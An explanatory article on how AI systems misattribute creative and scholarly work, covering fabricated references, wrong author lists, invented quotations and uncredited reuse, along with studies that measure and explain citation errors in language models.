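# Misattribution of creative and intellectual work by AI systems

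## What it means to credit a work, and how AI systems get it wrong

Attribution means stating who made a work, or where a statement, an idea or a piece of code came from. Bylines, signatures on paintings, footnotes and software licence notices are all examples. AI systems produce attributions too, when someone asks a chatbot who wrote a poem or has it draft a list of references. Some of these name the wrong person as the creator of a real work, and others credit real people with works that do not exist. AI systems also reproduce other people's text, code and ideas without attribution.

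Careers depend on credit. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors opens its guidance, *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, by noting the "academic, social, and financial implications" of authorship. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, also gives authors a moral right to claim a work as theirs.

Readers need attribution to check what they read. A 2026 research letter in *The Lancet*, quoted by Currier (2026), treats every reference as an implicit assertion that a source exists and supports the claim beside it. If the source does not exist, the reader cannot weigh the evidence.

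Attribution also establishes who is responsible for a work. Under the ICMJE's criteria, an author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted it or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for its accuracy and integrity. Someone who meets only some of these conditions belongs in the acknowledgements. A chatbot cannot be an author, however much of the text it produced, because it cannot answer for any of it. In *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, the Council of Science Editors calls accountability and transparency the ultimate reason for identifying authors.

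### Language models, memory and retrieval

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. It produces an answer a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on the ones before it. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, not a library of documents that the model can consult. In recall from memory, the model answers from its parameters alone, as when a chatbot names a novel's author without looking anything up. In retrieval, the system fetches documents from the web or a database during the task, and the model composes its answer from them.

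Retrieval can give the model access to a correct record, but the model usually still has to write out the reference, and it can introduce errors as it does. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) argues for this reason that a database connection is not enough by itself.

Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when neither the training data nor the supplied documents support it. The term covers far more than misattribution, including errors such as a wrong date in a biography. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes fabricated references, which cite papers that do not exist, from references that get the details of a real paper wrong. False references have already appeared in hundreds of published papers.

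### The parts of a reference

A bibliographic reference has a fixed form. It usually lists the authors, the title, the venue (the journal, conference or publisher) and the year, often a volume and page numbers, and in many cases an identifier. *GhostCite* (2026) observes that this fixed form makes references easy to imitate. A model can fill in each element plausibly, for example with the surnames of researchers in the field and a journal that covers the subject. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the resulting references, in which each element looks correct alone but the combination matches no real publication.

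The most common identifier for scholarly work is the DOI, or digital object identifier. It has a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, as in 10.1000/182, an example from the DOI Foundation's *The Identifier*. Entering a DOI into the foundation's lookup service, which is called resolving it, leads to the object or to information about it, even if the object has moved to another address. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2025), the international standard for the system, defines a DOI name as an opaque string with no discernible meaning of its own, so a paper's DOI has to be looked up and can't be worked out from its title and authors. But many publishers follow patterns when they compose suffixes, so an invented DOI can still look right.

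A DOI that resolves may not belong to the work cited. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley, who works for the citation-checking software company Grounded AI, gives a published reference to an article on thyroid nodules. Its DOI leads to a completely different article, and the cited article appears not to exist. A reference can also give a broken DOI for a real paper. A reference is therefore verifiable if its title and identifier lead to the same real work, even if other details are wrong.

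### One paper as an example

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network weigh the other parts of a text as it processes each part. The official conference record lists eight authors. The first four are Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar and Jakob Uszkoreit, followed by Llion Jones, Aidan N. Gomez, Łukasz Kaiser and Illia Polosukhin. According to a footnote, which also describes what each person did, they contributed equally and are listed in random order. The usual short form, "Vaswani et al.", therefore names only the person who happened to be listed first. The eight also thank two colleagues, Nal Kalchbrenner and Stephan Gouws, for comments, corrections and inspiration.

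### Wrong authors on a real work

A model asked who wrote the paper might leave out Polosukhin, or add Kalchbrenner, who is named in the paper's acknowledgements and reference list but is not an author. It might also give the author list of another paper on translation. These are all wrong-author errors, because the work is real and the title is correct.

A false author list is easy to prove by comparing the names with the publisher's record. *CiteAudit* (2026), which classifies such errors, counts a list as false when it cannot be matched to a verified record after allowing for normal variation in names. "A. Gomez" for "Aidan N. Gomez" is fine, and so is "Lukasz" for "Łukasz." Readers understand "et al.," so it should not count as leaving out the other authors.

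Authors left out of a reference lose credit, and a citation index may fail to connect the reference to their paper. People who had nothing to do with the work may be cited for it. Morley describes a published reference that credited a paper on human fat cells to three scientists who had not written it, though they had published together on a different subject.

### An invented work under a real name

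Suppose a model cites Vaswani, Shazeer and Gomez, "Recurrence-Free Translation with Deep Attention", in the 2019 volume of the same conference's proceedings. This is a fabricated reference because no such paper exists, even though the conference is real and the three researchers are real people who worked on this subject.

Showing that a cited work does not exist is harder than showing that it does. A failed search in one database is weak evidence because indexes have gaps and delays. Jeremiah (2026), in *Broken citation or academic misconduct?*, notes that updates to Google Scholar can take a year or longer. The best evidence comes from checking where the reference says the work was published. The table of contents of a proceedings volume can be checked in full, and if the title is missing, the reference as written is false. A search for the title elsewhere can then show whether the paper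 is real but cited with the wrong venue. Translations and obscure journals call for more caution.

The line between a fabricated reference and a badly copied one is not always clear. Any specialist would recognise "Attention Is All That Is Needed", with the right eight authors and the right year, as the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". *CiteAudit* would still label the reference hallucinated, because its title does not match the exact or canonical one. Two people can therefore count different numbers of fabrications in the same list of references, depending on where they draw the line.

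A reader who looks up a fabricated reference wastes time, and one who does not may believe in evidence that does not exist. The reference also credits the people it names with a work they never wrote and may have to disown.

### Invented words under a real name

A user who asks for a striking quotation from the paper might get an invented one, attributed to Shazeer, that dismisses all earlier translation systems as worthless. The paper actually compares its results with those systems and credits them throughout.

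If a false quotation cites a document, searching the cited version is enough to disprove it. A quotation with no source is much harder to disprove, because nobody can search everything a person has said in talks and interviews. A checker can usually establish only that they found no record of the words, though a denial from the supposed speaker strengthens the case against the quotation. It is reasonable to ask whoever publishes the quotation for its source, and to treat it as unsupported until they provide one.

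A false quotation most directly harms its supposed speaker. Unlike a wrong author list, which misstates who did the work, it misstates what that person thinks, and it can damage their standing with colleagues or the public.

### A real source cited for what it does not say

A model might write "The Transformer outperforms earlier networks at recognising images" and cite the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", with every detail of the reference correct. But the paper does not support the claim. Its experiments cover only translation and the grammatical analysis of sentences, and its conclusion mentions images, audio and video as plans for later work.

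*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether a passage *P* supports a statement *s*. The statement must be clear when read alone, and an ordinary reader must accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The test does not measure whether *s* is true. A claim about Transformers and images may be correct because of later research and still fail the test when it is cited to the 2017 Transformer paper.

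*P* also has to be the version that the writer cited. The abstract of *Attention is All you Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) exists in two versions, which report different scores on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. For English to German, the preprint's abstract gives 28.4 and the one on the conference's website gives 27.5. The preprint also gives two scores for English to French, 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the results section. A checker who looked in only one place could mark a correct citation as false.

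Readers who trust the citation end up believing something the source does not justify. The cited authors seem to have made a claim they never made, and others may criticise them for it.

### Uncredited reuse

A model can reproduce text from a work without crediting it. For example, a user might ask for an introduction to machine translation and receive several sentences from a paper's abstract, copied word for word or with a few words changed, with no reference. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns that AI tools may incorporate material from sources without proper attribution.

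A side-by-side comparison is evidence of copying only if the overlap is too long or distinctive to be explained by coincidence or stock phrasing. The definition of *Plagiarism* in the US Code of Federal Regulations similarly excludes the limited use of nearly identical phrases that describe a commonly used method. For example, Vaswani and colleagues report that they "used beam search with a beam size of 4", a standard way of choosing among candidate translations. Dozens of researchers could write that sentence independently, but nobody would reproduce the paper's whole abstract by accident.

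The original authors lose credit for their words. A user who publishes the output under their own name is also at risk, perhaps without knowing it, because they have published someone else's sentences.

### An existing result presented as new

The last error can occur without any copied wording. A model asked for an original translation system design might describe a network that relies on attention alone, without recurrence (processing a text step by step, in order). It might then call the design novel, although the idea has been public since 2017.

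To show that a model's claim of novelty is false, one needs an earlier publication and a judgement, usually an expert's, that the two ideas are the same. This evidence does not show that the model's output derives from that publication, which is harder to prove because people, and perhaps models, can reach the same idea independently.

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) is a good example of how to state a claim of novelty. The paper did not introduce attention, and it cites earlier work on it, including a 2014 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. It claims to present the first model of its kind to rely entirely on attention. A chatbot that credits the 2017 paper with inventing attention denies Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio credit for their earlier work.

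Copyright offers little help in such cases. Article 2 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty (WIPO, 1996) limits protection to expressions and excludes ideas, procedures and mathematical concepts as such. Research ethics is broader. The US definition of plagiarism covers another person's ideas, processes and results as well as their words, so taking an idea without credit can be plagiarism even if it infringes no copyright. Missing credit harms the original authors and also users who build on a supposed discovery, then learn from a reviewer that it is years old.

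### A model's error, a failure to check, and fraud

If the invented 2019 paper appears in a manuscript's reference list, the reference alone doesn't show where it came from. A chatbot may have produced it and the authors never checked, the authors may have made it up, or it may have come from another paper's reference list. Wrong references existed long before AI, and Jeremiah lists reference managers, publishers' records and search tools among their sources. Weber-Boer, whom Nature (2026) interviewed, points out that human and machine errors often overlap. Good evidence that a model made the error would be a record of its output or a trace in the text that only a model would leave.

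A model has no duty of care and cannot commit misconduct, but the people who use its output can. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* requires them to review the output carefully and make sure all quoted material is properly attributed. Jeremiah's routine for doing so is to confirm that the source exists, compare its details with the publisher's record, and read the relevant part to see whether it supports the claim.

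Some institutions now penalise the failure to check a model's output in its own right. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, imposes a one-year ban when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check the output. Such evidence includes references to non-existent papers and leftover comments from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Under this standard, the researchers who submitted the manuscript could face a ban even if they believed the 2019 paper was real.

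Fraud requires more than misattribution. For research supported by the US Public Health Service, the Code of Federal Regulations allows a finding of misconduct only if someone departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error does not count. Recklessness is the difficult case. An author who pastes in forty references from a chatbot without opening any of them did not set out to deceive anyone, but may find it hard to call the result an honest mistake.

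Direct evidence of intent is scarce. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, writes in ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise* that it rarely sees evidence such as an agreement or a payment, and has to judge from suspicious patterns. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) likewise advises institutions to check whether a problem happened more than once, whether other researchers could easily have made the same mistake, and whether the person took reasonable steps to correct it.

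## How a language model recalls who wrote something

If someone asks a chatbot who wrote a particular paper and it has no search tool, it has to recall the names from memory. It can make a mistake by answering when it can't recall them reliably, or by giving plausible names instead of the real ones.

Nobody programmed these steps. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that language models learn their own strategies during training, and that even their developers can't simply look inside a model to see what they are. Researchers therefore study these strategies either by asking a model thousands of questions and looking for patterns in its errors, or by measuring and altering its internal activity while it answers.

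### Whether to answer at all

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the model that match something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a second, more readable model with 30 million features to imitate part of Haiku. They used it to trace which features strengthened or weakened others as Haiku produced an answer. They then tested their hypotheses on Haiku itself by turning features up or down and recording how the answer changed.

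In one test, researchers gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport that Michael Batkin plays. Haiku had no information about anyone of that name, but it completed the sentence with "pickleball". Training on prediction encourages such guessing, because sentences of that kind nearly always end with the name of a sport. When the researchers asked Haiku the same thing in its chat format, it apologised and declined to name a sport. Later training teaches the chat assistant to decline in such cases, although scoring rules that reward guessing can counteract this.

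In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default. Features that respond to the format itself switch them on, and "unknown name" features strengthen them. A familiar name weakens them. When Haiku was asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated a more general group of features for known people and known answers. That group suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

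The interventions mostly fitted this account. Turning up the known-answer features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess. Turning them down sometimes made it answer the Jordan question with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

### A familiar name and a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It wrongly named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper on image recognition by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

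None of the known-answer features was active for Batson. When the researchers turned them on, Haiku made up an answer, and the effect grew as they turned the features up. For Karpathy, several of these features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. Haiku declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though Haiku could not recall a paper by him. Once Haiku had begun to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess.

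The check in this example responds to whether the person is familiar, but a wrong-author error depends on the link between the person and the work. If the same thing happens in other models, well-known researchers may be especially likely to receive credit for papers they did not write. Declining to answer gave Batson no credit for the papers he has written, but it was still the better response.

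Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and many interventions had an interesting effect only when they were far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The Karpathy case is good evidence that a wrong-author error can arise in this way in one model, but it doesn't show how common such errors are.

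### Scoring a list of authors

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) measured the error rate on a large scale by giving models a paper's title and year and asking for its authors.

They began with ten million randomly chosen records from the Open Academic Graph, a 2019 snapshot of the scholarly literature, and filtered them down to 1.92 million English-language journal and conference papers. They then took up to 100 of these papers for each combination of eight scientific fields and 13 citation levels, 9,108 in all. They put the question to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which had access to search.

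An author list can be partly right, so a simple count of correct and incorrect answers would lose information. The researchers instead counted three things for each paper: *M*, the real authors whom the model named; *H*, the names it gave that do not belong to the paper; and *U*, the real authors it left out. Their main measure is the share of errors among all the names involved:

HR₂ = (*H* + *U*) / (*M* + *H* + *U*)

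A score of 0 means a perfect list, and 1 means that no name was right. If a model gives one correct name and three invented ones for a paper with four authors, *M* is 1, *H* is 3, and *U* is 3 because three real authors are missing. The score is (3 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 3) = 6/7, or about 0.86. A model that gave only the correct name would score 3/4, which is only slightly better. The measure penalises leaving an author out as heavily as inventing one.

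Two names match if the surname and first initial agree, and the order of the names does not matter. A list with the right authors in the wrong order therefore scores 0, as does one that replaces an author with someone else with the same surname and first initial.

### Famous papers and obscure ones

For papers with two citations or fewer, all three models had an average error above 0.98. The error fell as citations rose, reaching 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on papers with more than 4,096 citations. Even among papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations, which most researchers would consider very successful, an average of 58% of the names the models gave were wrong.

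Most papers are much less famous than that. In the collection of 1.92 million, the median paper had seven citations, 79% had fewer than 33, and only 178 had more than 4,096. The test sample over-represents famous papers so that every citation level has enough papers. Its overall averages, from 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4o, therefore understate the error to expect on a paper picked at random.

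Every model made fewer errors on more-cited papers in every field. The pattern was weakest in materials science and strongest in computer science. Zhong and colleagues suggest that free access to papers and constant online discussion give models more to learn from in computer science. After they controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of a paper's citations still cut the odds of error by about a third. Rewording the prompt to stress care or expertise made no reliable difference to the pattern in DeepSeek-R1, the only model on which they tested this.

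These error rates are for forced answers. The prompt told the models to return only a list of names, and each of its six worked examples gave such a list, so the models had no permitted way to decline. The researchers acknowledge that their figures may therefore overstate how often a deployed chatbot would name false authors. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may recall more.

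The models also padded short author lists. For single-author papers, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. For papers with eleven or more authors, they gave 10 names, of which 7 were wrong. The padding followed each field's habits. The models gave an average of 3.1 names for single-author papers in medicine, where large teams are normal, and 2.1 for those in mathematics. A sole author may therefore be listed alongside people who did not contribute, or left out entirely.

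Authors further down the list were more likely to be missing. Among GPT-4o's answers with at least one correct name, 42% omitted the first author and 71% omitted the tenth. The last author, who in many fields is the senior researcher, had no advantage.

Zhong and colleagues also estimated the ethnic mix of the names the models invented, using software that guesses ethnicity from surnames, a rough method. Overall, the mix was close to that of real authors. Chinese names, for example, made up 17.3% of the invented names and 16.2% of those in the collection. But the models invented fewer distinct Russian and French names than the literature would suggest, and more distinct English, Korean and Japanese ones.

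### Recognising authors the model can't name

A wrong answer could mean that the model never learned who wrote a paper, or that it did but fails to recall the names when asked. To distinguish between the two, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on the same papers, with four author lists for each paper, one of them correct. In the first version, the wrong lists contained random names from the same field. In the hardest version, each wrong list kept the real first author and replaced one other author with one of the first author's past collaborators. For a single-author paper, the wrong options were three of the author's collaborators.

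The table compares GPT-4o's free answers, scored as 1 − HR₂, with its results on the two versions. The researchers adjusted the multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses, so 0 means pure guessing and 1 means a perfect score.

| Citations | Free answer | Choice among random lists | Choice among lists with one collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.009 | 0.789 | 0.528 |
| 17–32 | 0.033 | 0.925 | 0.655 |
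| 129–256 | 0.075 | 0.983 | 0.787 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.271 | 0.982 | 0.868 |
| Over 4,096 | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.945 |

GPT-4o's free answers scored worse than 0.5 on 8,342 papers. It still picked the correct author list for 93.9% of these in the first version of the test and 76.9% in the hardest. Psychologists have long known that people recognise more than they can recall, and Zhong and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the model. They attribute most of its errors to a failure to retrieve what it has learned, and only some to a complete absence of knowledge.

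The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Random names from a field mostly belong to people who never worked together, so a model may be able to pick out the real team even if it has learned nothing about the paper. Swapping in a collaborator removes that clue but adds another, because when each wrong list differs from the right one by a single name, the right list is usually the one most like the other three. For a paper with several authors, a good test-taker could often find it without reading the title. Showing GPT-4o the four lists with no title would measure how much these clues help.

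Recognition is also of little use to a reader who has only the title, because someone else has to supply the correct list first.

### What the model registers before the first name

Companies do not expose the internal activity of closed models such as GPT-4o, so Zhong and colleagues turned to two open ones, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of the question, just before it started naming authors. Then they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the paper's citation count from that state.

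The probe explained about 62% of the variation in log citation counts for Qwen and 59% for Mistral. The wording of the title alone explained 13%, and the field, year, title length and number of authors together explained 4%. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among the papers, the probe explained none of the variation, so the result is not an artefact of fitting a formula to a large amount of data. The model's internal state therefore contains a good deal of information about how famous a paper is before the model writes any name.

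Error was lower for papers that the probe rated as more famous. A statistical breakdown linked 67% of the association between citations and error to this internal signal in Qwen, and 52% in Mistral. Because this evidence is correlational, the researchers also ran an experiment. For each model, they took 50 papers that it normally attributed correctly and pushed its internal state away from the pattern typical of correct answers. Error rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral.

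Random pushes of the same size also raised the error, to between 30% and 48% in Qwen and to about 50% in Mistral, so much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Pushing in the opposite direction did not correct the model's answers for papers it had gotten wrong. The researchers therefore do not claim that this signal is the mechanism behind the errors, or that adjusting it could fix them.

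This signal clearly resembles the known-name features in Haiku. In both cases, something like familiarity registers inside the model before it answers. But the models and methods differ, and neither study shows that the signals are the same. If such a signal proves reliable, developers could use it to trigger a search when a paper looks obscure, which is one direction Zhong and colleagues propose.

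### Which parts of a reference a model learns first

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for full references to five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no real paper.

The references to real papers became more accurate as citation counts rose, with a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale. According to Niimi, GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing a plausible reference to reproducing the real one when a paper has around 90 citations, and it reproduces references almost word for word from 1,248 citations.

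The second threshold is weak because it is only the lowest citation count among the references that clustered near a perfect match, and Niimi's examples of errors include papers well above it. One is "Switch Transformers", by William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer, which had 3,143 citations. GPT-4.1 credited it to Shazeer and four other people, omitting Zoph and the first author, Fedus. This is an error of 6/7 on the measure used by Zhong and colleagues.

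The thresholds also look optimistic because the larger study found much higher error rates. One probable reason for the difference is that GPT-4.1 recommended the papers in Niimi's study, and so tended to produce ones it could recall, whereas Zhong and colleagues chose the papers themselves. Niimi's numbers are best treated as rough indications because they come from 100 references from one model in one discipline.

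Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names stayed mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable throughout. Niimi suggests that titles and first authors appear in many kinds of web text, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. The "et al." convention probably contributes, since a blog post that mentions "Vaswani et al." leaves out the other seven authors. The method partly explains the advantage of titles, however, because Niimi matched generated references to real papers mainly by title.

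Years showed no relation to citation counts. Niimi's explanation is that GPT-4.1 estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt specified "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four faulty records that Niimi prints in detail are dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

### Similar records merged into one

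A language model can get the reference to a famous paper wrong when the paper's record resembles others. GPT-4.1 produced a reference to "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which it attributed to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues and placed in a 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. Goodfellow's team published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in that journal in 2020. The 2020 paper had 19,612 citations. Neither paper has the subtitle, which sounds like that of a survey article on the subject. Niimi treats the reference as a faulty one to the 2020 paper. Under the strict rule about titles in *CiteAudit*, it would be a hallucinated reference.

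With less familiar material, a model can combine names and titles from unrelated works. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model gave "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. No such paper exists. Chitturi and Raghunathan are both listed as authors on a 2007 article about product preferences, and the title of a 2005 article by Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee begins with "RFM and CLV". A reader who half remembers the 2005 article may find the false reference convincing, and Fader, Hardie and Lee get no credit.

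Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, an early model of memory in which similar stored patterns can blend into a false one. Niimi does not claim to have found such blending inside GPT-4.1.

### Books and their authors

*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify the source of more than 3,000 English passages from 20 well-known books, including *Pride and Prejudice*, *Dune* and *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4o named both title and author correctly for 92.3% of the passages that mentioned a character. The average across all the models tested was 63.8%. Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, probably because they came out too late to be in the models' training data.

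Characters' names were an important clue. The name "Gatsby", for example, is almost enough by itself for a model to identify F. Scott Fitzgerald. When the researchers hid characters' names, average accuracy on the English passages fell from 63.8% to 33.6%. Scrambling the words of a passage mattered much less, usually lowering accuracy by only a few percentage points.

The exact wording was not essential either. The researchers machine-translated passages into six languages, including Sesotho and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation of the books. GPT-4o still identified the title and author for 69.4% of the passages, so its association between these books and their authors does not depend entirely on the original language.

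In the researchers' breakdown of errors, the models named another popular book 61% of the time and abstained the other 39%, even though the prompt required a guess. Sometimes only the title was wrong, as when a model correctly named J. K. Rowling but picked the wrong Harry Potter novel.

*OWL* can't establish whether obscure novelists lose credit to famous ones, because every book in its main test is well known. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect evidence that they do in *Speak, Memory*. They took passages from 571 works of fiction, hid a character's name in each, and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 succeeded on 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It averaged 24% on novels published before 1923, but 2% on English-language fiction from outside the US and UK and 1.7% on novels by Black authors.

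When GPT-4 answered wrongly, it gave names from the books it had memorised best about four times as often as names from the books it had memorised least. The test concerned characters, not authors, but famous books clearly influenced its guesses about other books.

### Does fame cause correct credit?

Fame predicts correct credit in all of the larger tests, but this does not prove that repetition in the training data is the cause. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on books with more copies on the web. The correlation between its performance and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the number of copies and GPT-4's performance. A popular book appears on more websites, but also in more datasets and more academic articles that quote it, and the model could have learned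 from any of these.

Citation counts are only a stand-in for what a model saw in training. The developers of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have not published their training data, so Zhong and colleagues checked citation counts against open collections of training text. In the larger collection, papers with at most two citations appeared 0.02 times on average, and those with more than 4,096 appeared 661 times. Google results were less helpful as a check because, after the researchers removed extreme values, the average stayed at about three results per paper until papers had more than 128 citations. The citation counts date from September 2025, so some papers may have become famous after a model's training ended.

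The interventions are the only causal evidence here. Changing certain internal activity makes Haiku guess or decline, and makes Qwen and Mistral name more wrong authors. But all the interventions were on finished models, so they don't explain how training produced that activity.

None of these studies tested the effect of repetition directly, which would mean training several models on text that differed only in how often it named certain papers' authors, and then asking each model who wrote those papers. Repetition is still the most plausible explanation, partly because earlier research by Carlini and colleagues, cited by Niimi and by Zhong and colleagues, found that models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data. A direct test could also show which kind of repetition matters, since thousands of mentions of a paper's title, or of its first author alone,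 may do little to help a model recall the other authors.

Users can act on the correlation without knowing its cause. About 97% of the names the three models gave for papers with five to eight citations were wrong, and the median paper in the collection falls in that range.

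## How often models get references wrong when asked

People who write with a chatbot usually ask it for a reading list or a reference to support a sentence, and rarely ask who wrote a given title. The model therefore has to choose a work as well as describe it. In an early study of this, published in 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and the newer GPT-4 fabricated 18%, as Naser recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

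Later tests have produced error rates from almost zero to almost 100%. The models vary a great deal, and so do the tests' tasks and definitions of an error.

### Twenty-six models and a missing reference

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one reference with a placeholder in each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers. They asked 26 models, released by eight developers between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference. Each answer had to include the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, either a DOI or a number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. None of the models had web search. Repeated runs produced 24,518 usable responses.

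A model could give any real paper, not just the original reference. A program searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and the researchers reviewed the close matches by hand. They sorted the responses into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title belongs to a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
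| Partial match | The title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to give a reference | 1.7% |

One partial match gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

A reference counted as fully correct only if it was verifiable and its journal, year and authors matched the paper's record. Only 14.9% of responses met this standard, and no model exceeded 54.6%.

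These averages include some very weak models. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated references 98.4% of the time and never produced a verifiable one. For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. The five models released in 2026 did better as a group, with 35.3% of responses fabricated and 31.8% correct in every field.

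In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print. They wanted to see whether the same text would lead models to fabricate again. It often did, but the invented titles bore little resemblance to the printed ones. These passages may have made the task unusually hard, because there may be no real paper that fits them well, and models could do better on ordinary text. However, the researchers did not check whether the real papers that models cited supported the passages, so some of the 14.9% may be accurate references to irrelevant work.

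### Real papers with the wrong authors

Among verifiable references to real papers, the journal was correct in 97.1%, the year in 95.8%, and the author list in only 51.7%. The faulty lists typically had the right first author followed by invented coauthors, which fits Niimi's finding that models learn titles and first authors before other names.

The scoring rule required the names to match the real list from the beginning and in order, by surname and first initial, but a model could stop early and write "et al." For "Attention Is All You Need", "Vaswani et al." and "Vaswani, Shazeer, et al." would both be correct, but "Vaswani, Parmar, et al." would not, because Shazeer comes second. On the measure that Zhong and colleagues used, "Vaswani et al." has an error of 7/8, because it leaves out seven of the eight authors.

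The rule therefore allows omissions but penalizes false names. A model could have scored full marks by giving only the correct first author, but in nearly half of the verifiable references the models went on to give wrong names. Some of the difference between two models' scores could also come from how many names each one gives.

The table shows how loosely the ability to find a real paper goes with the ability to name its authors.

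| Model | Responses with a verifiable reference | Correct author lists among those references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score about the same on a test of only whether the papers they cite exist, but Opus 4.6 was correct in every field in 54.6% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 19.9%. The gap in author accuracy is too large to be due to chance in which passages the researchers chose, with 95% confidence intervals of 67.7% to 88.3% for Opus 4.6 and 19.2% to 38.8% for Sonnet 4.5.

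### Counting the refusals

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses. In another 52.1%, it declined to give a reference, replying that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. The remaining 37.7% named a real paper, so 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and fabricated in 13.0% of its responses. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 102 false references from Opus 4.8 and 130 from Sonnet 4.5. But a given reference from Opus 4.8 is more likely to be false than one from Sonnet 4.5.

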